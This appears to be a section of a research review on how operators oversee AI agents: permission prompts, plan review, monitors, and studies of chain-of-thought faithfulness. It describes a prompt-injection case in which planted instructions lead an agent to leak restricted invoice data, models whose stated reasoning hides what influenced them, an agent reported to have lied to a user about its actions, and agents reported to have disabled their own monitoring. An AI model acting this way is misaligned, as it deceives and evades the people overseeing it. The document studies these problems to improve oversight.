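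Expertise could make explanations more useful. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier research in which no form of explanation much helped people who knew little about the subject. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that non-experts are more likely to rely too much on AI because they are less able to judge whether it is right. An engineer who knows the network can recognise a wrong reason that an online participant would miss.

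The best evidence that explanations can help people use AI advice comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), which tested factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and radiologists looking for lesions in chest X-rays. Some received AI advice alone, and others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists. Both groups knew what to look for and could judge the marked area themselves, so the heat maps made the advice easier to check. Operators approving a rollback can rarely tell whether it is safe by looking in one place.

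Expertise does not protect people from being misled by a fluent explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in neuroradiology, the reading of brain and spine scans, in which detailed rationales from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. They seem to have taken the fluency as a sign of competence.

Professional software developers also accept proposals they have not fully examined. In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), 10 practitioners described how they review the plans that coding agents write before changing any code. Six skimmed or rushed some reviews, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the change or inspect the code later. This can be sensible, since L is small when a mistake is reversible. However, one developer skipped a section of a plan and estimated that reading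 it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

The general findings of these experiments are more likely to apply to operators than the exact percentages are. Explanations can also make professionals more likely to agree with bad proposals, and professionals can benefit from evidence that is quick to check. But the online participants who accepted 83% of wrong answers were answering trivia questions that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, so engineers won't necessarily accept harmful rollbacks at the same rate.

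Short experiments say least about how behaviour changes with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took such changes into account. They distinguish the effect of receiving assistance for the first time from the further effect of getting used to it:

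overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The same equation applies to adding an explanation. Suppose engineers who see explanations for the first time catch 10 more harmful proposals in every 100 than they would without them. After a year, they have started to skim and catch 15 fewer than they would if the explanations were still new. The overall effect is then a loss of five, though a one-session experiment would have shown a gain of about 10. Habituation could also increase the number they catch if they learn which parts of an explanation expose faults. To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow the same operators for months and compare them with colleagues who never saw the explanations and others who had only just started to see them.

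## Experiments on what an AI agent's permission prompt shows

An AI agent can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. Products reserve fuller displays, such as plans and line-by-line comparisons, for approving whole plans and file edits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80, users had let the agent run without asking permission. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

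### When every part of the request looks fine

A permission prompt can describe an action exactly and still not show what is wrong with it. In the invoice example from the first section, the agent read a supplier's note that contained planted instructions and then copied the forbidden rows into the auditor's file, but its request to send the file looked ordinary.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because an operator can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. To refuse the invoice request for the right reason, the operator must know that the user restricted the auditor to totals, that the agent built the file from raw rows, and that it is about to send that file. A conventional prompt shows only the last of these facts, and often only part of it.

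Hossain and colleagues tested what a permission prompt should show by assigning 80 volunteers to four different prompts, 20 to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

The first prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments passed to the tool, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of events in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them to show what approving the action would do. It quoted the restriction, showed the file's history beside the pending action, and stated above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It did not call this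 a violation, so participants still had to compare the statement with the restriction. They could also open the events that supported the statement.

| Prompt | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d' | c | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Plus exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
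| Plus restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

### Better judgment and more suspicion

The values of d' (sensitivity) and c (the threshold for refusing) come from the pooled decisions, using the formulas in the first section. With the short description, participants rejected 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45.0%) and 10 of 120 legitimate ones (8.3%):

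d' = z(45.0%) − z(8.3%) = −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.26

c = −½ × (−0.126 − 1.383) = 0.75

With the consequence prompt, they rejected 91 unsafe requests (75.8%) and 17 legitimate ones (14.2%):

d' = z(75.8%) − z(14.2%) = 0.701 − (−1.073) = 1.77

c = −½ × (0.701 − 1.073) = 0.19

Participants were therefore better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, and they also refused more readily. If they had kept the threshold from the short description, the higher d' alone would have lowered the approval rate for unsafe requests from 55% to about 45% and raised the rate for legitimate ones to about 95%. Their greater readiness to refuse lowered the rate for unsafe requests further, to 24%, and brought the rate for legitimate ones down to 86%.

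The change in threshold is also the more certain of the two. A rough calculation that treats all the decisions as independent gives a standard error of 0.28 for the rise of 0.52 in sensitivity (d') and 0.14 for the fall of 0.57 in threshold (c). The true uncertainty is larger, because each person made 12 decisions and those aren't independent of one another. The gain in sensitivity is probably real but could still be due to chance.

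More suspicion was useful in this experiment because half of the requests were unsafe. Suppose the network system from the first section makes 100 proposals, 10 of them harmful, and engineers approve them at the same rates as in the experiment. With the consequence prompt, they would stop about three more harmful changes than with the short description, but they would also refuse about five more sound ones and spend roughly 28 more minutes reading. Their overall accuracy would fall from 87% to 85%. That could be a good trade for rollbacks that might delete another team's work, but a poor one for requests to read a log file.

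### Arranging the facts

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving participants more facts. It is less clear whether the way the facts were arranged also helped. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the full log and 29 of 120 with the consequence prompt. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that includes zero, from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

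The better evidence for the arrangement is that participants decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log, though the interval for this difference only just excludes zero. They rated the two prompts about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than the short description. The time saving fits the maze experiments in the previous section, where an explanation helped when it made checking easier.

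The arrangement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress too much when data passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, and professional operators who rarely see a violation may behave differently. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis (publish a plan for it before collecting the data).

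Every consequence statement in the experiment was also correct. In real use, a monitoring program would have to work out the consequence from a record of which files the agent read, copied and shared. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor and tested it on 120 points at which an agent was about to break a restriction. It flagged 107, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. With an incomplete record, it caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, compared with 69 when the record was complete. In the missed cases, a harmless-sounding statement would give the operator a new reason to approve the action. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice a wrong or incomplete statement, and say such a study is needed.

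The monitor could also block actions without asking anyone. When it did, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in six of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. This suggests letting the monitor block clear violations and sending the operator the cases it cannot judge, with a note on the missing evidence.

### Rules written in advance

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer people who tire of constant permission requests only one alternative, which is to let an AI model check the actions. Users could also write their own rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study of 113 people who did not work in software.

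All participants supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information. The prompts described each action in the same words in all three groups.

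The people who wrote rules had the least protection. Their setup blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the AI model's review, but that difference did not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules themselves allowed few overreach actions. Of the 148 that the agent carried out in the rule-writing group, users had personally approved 133. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent referred most decisions to them during the day, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about (67%). People who were asked about every action individually approved only 40% of the same seven actions.

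Selection could explain part of this gap. People who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, which left more permissive people to answer them. But selection cannot explain the whole gap, because rule-writers approved 133 of 245 actions, or 54%, even if every automatically blocked or allowed action is counted as not approved. That is still well above 40%. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this or any other cause. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

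Overreach was not always harmful. Many travellers would welcome a call to the airport to confirm their flight, and all 31 rule-writers who received a request for one agreed to it, as did 88% of the people asked to approve each action. Reading private messages is harder to justify, and the approval rates for it were 74% among rule-writers and 35% among people asked to approve each action. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked all such overreach without stopping any necessary action, though the rule-writers had no way of knowing this in advance. Only 10 of the 35 chose it.

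The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Participants saved only 13 seconds on average after accounting for the time they spent writing the rules, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group late in the study, which weakens the random assignment. However, Yan found a similar gap in blocked overreach among the 94 people from the original recruitment.

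### Faster checking with more false confidence

Operators may also have to judge a long piece of work after the agent has done most of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and keeps a trace, a record of its steps with descriptions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

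In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. The trace contained far more text than the participants wanted to read.

The second study tested three shorter displays that the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's process. A written summary linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed what a correct answer required, which requirements the agent had met, and what it had assumed (for example, that the family would bring no guests). When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. The displays were used on different tasks, which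 may account for some of this difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the plain trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

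When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the plain trace. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the plain trace. Because there were so few participants, both the time saving and the rise in confidence are uncertain.

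The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, 22 of 24 right answers with the plain trace, and all 24 right answers with the new display. The whole gain in accuracy therefore came from accepting two more right answers, and participants caught no more errors with the new display.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. They copied the agent's own account into the display, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a tick. The next section discusses whether such accounts are true. The assumptions, which participants praised, instead point to choices the reader may want to reject.

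### Revising a plan before the agent starts

Assumptions are also central to Waypoint, the system Felder and colleagues built after the interviews described in the previous section. One of their interviewees had received a plan that was impossible to carry out because of a network restriction documented in another team's wiki. The plan looked complete, and nothing in it showed that the agent had never consulted that wiki.

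A Waypoint plan lists the sources that the agent inspected and those it could not reach. It marks each assumption as supported by the code, taken from a named outside source, due for a later test, or unsupported. It gives the reasons for major decisions, the alternatives the agent rejected, and the tests that will check whether each stage worked. The plan collapses details that only the agent needs. Developers can comment on any line, reject an assumption, or edit the plan before they accept it.

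Sixteen developers used Waypoint for one task and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for another. Each task was to add a feature to a bookmark manager whose code the developers did not know. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with the ordinary mode, including the time the agent spent on revisions.

Participants spent the extra time on more substantial review. They made 83 separate comments and requests with Waypoint and 54 with the ordinary mode. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with six in the ordinary mode, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with seven. They made fewer requests about the plan's layout with Waypoint (seven, compared with 12). In seven of the 32 sessions, though, participants accepted the plan without any such comment or request.

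Participants felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan (3.9 versus 3.4 out of 5). In a direct comparison, 15 of 16 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. This resembles the false confidence in the trace study, except that Waypoint users had changed their plans, so they may have been more willing to proceed because the plans were better.

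Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans and checked whether they followed the requirements that participants had added. The agents followed 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary mode. This result favours Waypoint as a whole, but the difference cannot all be attributed to the display, because Waypoint also instructed the agent to check its work against the plan.

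All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, even one that left out the planned web and mobile changes. The researchers planted no faults in the plans, so the study cannot show whether Waypoint makes developers less likely to accept a bad one.

### One action or the whole plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) comes closest to directly comparing plan review with review of single actions. Its 248 participants used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the assistant's plan before it started, some could approve or change each action as it came up, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the tasks show what each kind of review can catch.

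| Task | What went wrong | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | The plan put both in one step, so the assistant made only one | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| A trip to Japan | The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Changing a weekday alarm | Nothing in the plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |

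The percentages measure how often the task ended correctly. People who reviewed only the actions could not fix the currency task, because no prompt appeared for the missing exchange. People who reviewed only the plan could not prevent the wrong itinerary, because the assistant chose it later. When the plan was already right, as in the alarm task, people who could edit it sometimes made it worse.

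Most participants missed the errors even when they could fix them. Before the assistant began, everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. Among those who could not edit the plan, the reported averages work out to 87% trust in both the three correct plans and the three flawed ones, so by this measure they could not tell them apart. Some of that trust was reasonable, because two of the flawed plans could still lead to a correct result. But the currency plan always failed without editing, and between 80% and 89% of these participants trusted it. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, an early model that made more mistakes than current agents do. The distinction between errors in a plan and errors in carrying it out should apply to newer agents better than the percentages do.

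The same division applies to the network example:

| Fault | Prompt for one action | Plan reviewed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The command restores the wrong configuration version | Visible in the exact command | Often not settled yet |
| No step checks whether the backup link can carry the load | No prompt appears for a missing step | Visible as a gap |
| The agent assumes nobody needs the new configuration | Visible if the prompt lists what the action will delete | Visible if the plan lists its assumptions |
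| The agent overwrites the saved configuration partway through | Visible only if the prompt includes the history | Absent from the plan |

The invoice violation is an example of the last of these faults. An operator would have been right to approve a plan to reconcile the invoices, prepare totals and send them to the auditor, because the agent departed from that plan only after reading the supplier's note. The operator would still have needed a prompt showing the file's history before the agent sent anything.

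Operators could also check the work at a few points during the task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) offers a method for choosing these points. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance that it has made no mistake after n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is right 87.5% of the time per step has a 59% chance of being error-free after four steps and 34% after eight. Frequent checks take up the operator's time, but late checks leave more steps to search and redo after an error. The method estimates the time spent on checking and on fixing errors, then picks the schedule with the shortest expected total.

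Forty-eight people tried both this schedule and a single check at the end, on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time per task by 13.5%, and each check was 38% shorter because people had fewer steps to review. Four fifths of them preferred the schedule. It cut task time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but saved almost no time when the mistake came in the middle and took slightly longer when the mistake came late.

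This schedule minimises time rather than harm, so an agent could delete a file between two checks. It also depends on the user spotting the error at each check. Once the user approves a checkpoint, the method treats every earlier step as correct, and if a later result looks wrong, the search starts from that checkpoint. An operator who approved the invoice file halfway through would then look for the fault only in the later steps.

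## Whether the explanation is true

An operator relies on both the recommendation and its explanation, and the explanation can be false even when the recommendation is right. In the network example, a rollback might be the right repair, but the system might have proposed it because of an old note in a support ticket and cited error logs as the reason. Approving the rollback does no immediate harm, but it leaves the engineer with a false idea of which evidence affects the system's proposals, and the engineer will use that idea to judge the next one.

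An explanation can be wrong about the network, for example by giving the backup link more spare capacity than it has. It can also be wrong about why the system made its recommendation. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the recommendation, but it can still be wrong about the network. If the system misread a log, a faithful explanation will repeat the misreading.

### Estimates of which inputs mattered

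Feature attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. One widely used method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. In principle, it adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output when added. A real model has too many inputs to try every order, so the software approximates the averages.

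Two methods of scoring inputs can disagree even when both work perfectly. Suppose the network system proposes a rollback if it finds either a recent configuration change or a certain error in the router's log, and it finds both. A method that removes one input at a time gives each a score of zero, because the system would still propose the rollback without it. SHAP averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. It gives each half the credit, because each is added first, and so triggers the proposal, in half of the orders. An engineer who sees only the zero scores might think that neither input mattered.

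Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap in AI-Driven Optical Networks with Structured Explainability*, used SHAP to explain an agent that chose routes on a simulated fibre network. They trained a second model to imitate the agent and applied SHAP to the imitation, so the scores describe the agent only as far as the imitation is accurate. Free spectrum on the fibre was the most important input in one version of the system. It became one of the least important when the researchers added a filter that removed some options before the agent chose, probably because the filter already ruled out full routes. An operator looking at the second set of scores could wrongly conclude that the system ignored capacity.

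Rezaei and colleagues also had a language model turn SHAP scores into short written explanations of another model's predictions. People rated 97.5% of these explanations as accurate. The researchers do not report changing the inputs that an explanation named to see whether the prediction changed, so the ratings do not establish that the explanations were faithful.

### Reasons written by a language model

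A language model can also write its own explanation, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the process that produced the answer. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They may then write a separate explanation for the user.

Sometimes the mismatch between an explanation and an action is visible. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined poker-playing agents that wrote down the strength of their hand and the rule for acting on it, then chose a move. In 218 decisions, the move broke the rule the agent had just stated. In 99.5% of these, the rule implied a raise and the agent did something more cautious. The agents had often described a hand as "marginal" when by their own numbers it was well above the threshold. A careful reader could catch this error because the rule and the move appear together, but could not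 tell if the model had composed a consistent explanation afterwards to fit its choice.

### A record of what the agent did

A separate system can record what the agent did without relying on the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this for their permission prompts.

Agents' accounts of their own actions can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had told a user it had not done something that it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

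A record of events can still mislead an operator about causes. If an agent opens both the raw invoices and the summary totals and then writes a file, the monitor treats the file as derived from both, even if the agent copied only the totals. This is cautious, but it could give an operator a false reason to refuse. The record also doesn't include the agent's motives, so it can show that the agent read a supplier's note before it copied the forbidden rows, but not that it copied them because of the note.

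### Planting a cue

Nobody can look up a language model's true reasons, so researchers create a case in which they know one of them. They ask a question, then ask it again with a planted cue that favours a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the cue very probably made the difference. The researchers then check whether the stated reasoning acknowledges it:

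faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue ÷ all switched answers

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their faithfulness rates as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. In a separate experiment that Young also cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

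A short calculation shows what these rates mean for an operator. Suppose half of the network system's proposals follow a stray opinion in a ticket, and its explanations mention the opinion only when it made the difference. If q is the share of proposals that the opinion decided, and m is the faithfulness rate, then:

chance that the opinion decided a proposal whose explanation omits it = q(1 − m) ÷ (1 − qm)

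If q is 50% and m is 25%, the chance is 43%, so an explanation that doesn't mention the opinion gives little reassurance. If m rises to 70%, the chance falls to 23%.

### The measurements of 2026

Young found an average faithfulness rate of roughly 70% across 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study used 498 multiple-choice questions and collected 10,276 cases in which a cue changed the answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful.

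Most of the rise in acknowledgment rates from 25% and 39% to about 70% is not evidence of progress, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its own rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

The measured rate also depends on the method used to judge the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports three rates for the same 10,276 cases. The rate is 69.7% when a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether the reasoning depended on the cue, and 74.4% with a search for telltale phrases. It rises to 82.6% when three other language models then judge the cases that the search missed.

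| Planted cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

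The gap is large for expert opinion because reasoning can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The phrase search counts the mention, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the professor's view was a reason for the answer, which is what an engineer would want to know. By that stricter standard, models most often failed to acknowledge the influence of an expert's opinion or their own earlier answer, both of which are common in incident tickets.

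A permission prompt that shows only the agent's finished explanation could also omit an influence that the agent had plainly acknowledged in its chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found such acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

The newest test varies where the cue comes from. Earlier tests put the cue in the user's message, but an agent gets its information mostly through tools, by opening logs, emails and tickets. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models the same text both in the user's message and through tools. The text revealed a person's preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, either in a summary or in raw material such as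 emails. Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated the decision to follow it.

All 15 models stated that decision less often when the cue arrived through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Some answers may have matched by coincidence, though Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

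Simple instructions did not solve the problem. When the researchers told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between how open they were about cues from tools and cues in user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

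Gema and colleagues also asked another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect when an answer had followed a preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Seeing the chain of thought raised its score by at most 0.02 for cues in the user's message, and made no detectable difference for cues from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, improved slightly with the chain of thought in both cases.

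Since 2025, researchers have found that some models acknowledge most planted cues in multiple-choice questions, but that acknowledgment drops in the conditions under which agents work. Both 2026 evaluations cover only open-weight models, so neither provides a rate for the strongest closed models.

### Predicting what a change would do

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. In the network example, an engineer's note might prompt the system to check the configuration, where it finds solid evidence and bases its proposal on that. An explanation that cites the evidence but omits the note is incomplete, but what it reports is true.

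In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) consider planted cues too narrow a test. They ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes, which resembles the test that Lumbroso proposed for reversal conditions. In 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 model misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. The code named two values "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the model made the error in one of 30 attempts. In another case, a model invented a file name because its instructions told it to respond with no other text. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

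An agent asked to justify a command would probably not give reasons like these, and current tools for examining a model's internal activity may not reveal them. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three such tools and asked it whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools helped it predict more accurately than it did from the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but hardly ever said that one caused the other.

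Running the edits is more informative. A full investigation took 5 to 15 experiments and cost about one or two dollars. An operations team could do that after an incident or when deciding whether to give an agent more freedom, but it would hardly be practical while the network is dropping packets. Even then, Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations their system wrote from these experiments are probably partly wrong.

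### What false explanations do to people

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the misinformation study mentioned in the section on laboratory experiments. In the experiment, 589 people each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label of "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Some of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

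A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

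People believed false headlines less when the explanation did not support its conclusion than when the argument was valid but had false premises. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, more inclined to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation. They rated their own knowledge, so this does not show that real expertise is useless. Engineers also have logs and graphs to check an explanation against, while people reading headlines have little to check.

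*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises experiments in which deliberately misleading explanations made people worse at classifying birds with AI support, and non-experts were affected most. In a similar task with architectural styles, people who had received incorrect explanations also did worse later, when they worked alone. A newcomer who learns a network from an assistant's briefs could pick up mistakes in the same way.

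A false explanation of a sound recommendation is particularly hard to notice. According to research cited in *AI Knows Best?*, most people try to reconcile the explanation with the recommendation instead of doubting the AI. When the recommendation is wrong, a poor explanation can help people notice the error. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) found that people performed best with explanations from an attribution method, though they considered these less helpful than human-written ones. The researchers suggest that the less convincing explanations made people more critical of the AI's answers.

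### Which claims the engineer can check

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the operator can check every claim in it, because an argument the system composed after making its choice may be sound. Checking must also take little effort, as the maze experiments showed, so the table sets a limit of one minute per claim for the network example.

| Claim | What the engineer can check in a minute | What remains unknown |
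|---|---|---|
| These two commands will run | The commands in a trusted record | Little |
| Packet loss began four minutes after a configuration change | The loss graph and the record of the change | Whether the change caused the loss |
| The backup link will run at 85% of capacity | The current load on both links | Whether traffic is about to rise |
| A saved copy can restore the current configuration | Whether the copy exists and matches | Whether restoring it works |
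| The diagnosis is 80% likely to be right | Nothing | How often past diagnoses at 80% were right |
| No other team needs the new configuration | Nothing, unless the other teams reply at once | Whether the rollback will delete their work |
| The timing is why the system proposed a rollback | Nothing | Whether it would propose one with different timing |

The reply works well for the reroute. If the main link carries 60 units of traffic and the backup carries 25 of a possible 100, the engineer can add 60 and 25 to confirm the 85%, and can approve the reroute without knowing why the system suggested it.

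Checking the stated reasons works badly for the rollback, which depends mainly on what caused the loss and whether another team needs the change. A minute's checking could disprove the claim that the change caused the loss, if the loss started first, but could not confirm it. The engineer should therefore delay the rollback until the other teams have answered. The system's actual reason for the recommendation matters mainly when the engineer has to trust an unverified claim, or when a manager is deciding whether the system may act alone.

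Checking every claim also cannot reveal what the explanation leaves out. All seven claims could be true, and the explanation could still fail to mention a ban on changes to the router until Monday. If the agent wrote the explanation as a paragraph, the omission would leave no visible gap. A prompt with a fixed field for such restrictions would at least show a blank when the system had not looked for any. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing missing evidence as missing.

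## What records from deployed systems show

An explanation can help only an operator who reads it, and an experiment with a dozen decisions per person cannot show what people do after months of prompts. The largest published record of everyday approvals comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring its individual and team subscribers to approve each action by default. In the new default, auto mode, a separate AI model checks Claude Code's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's data and its reasons for the change.

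### Approving commands, rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may be right, but a careful reviewer would also approve about 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were sound, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The plan rejections show that users are willing to refuse, but not that they catch dangerous plans, because a developer may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

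Users' settings are better evidence that many do not want to read prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python script, which lets the agent do almost anything. About 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 97% figure does not include commands that run without a prompt.

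### One dangerous command in a long session

To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it had no effect. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, and its totals show how often the two agreed:

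| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

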